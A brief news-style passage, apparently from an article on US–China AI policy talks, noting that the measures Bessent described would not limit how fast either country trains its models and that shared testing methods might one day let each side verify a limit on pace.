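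None of the measures Bessent described would limit how fast either country trains its models. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Shared testing methods could eventually make it possible to verify a limit on pace, but each government would first have to believe the other might accept such a limit.
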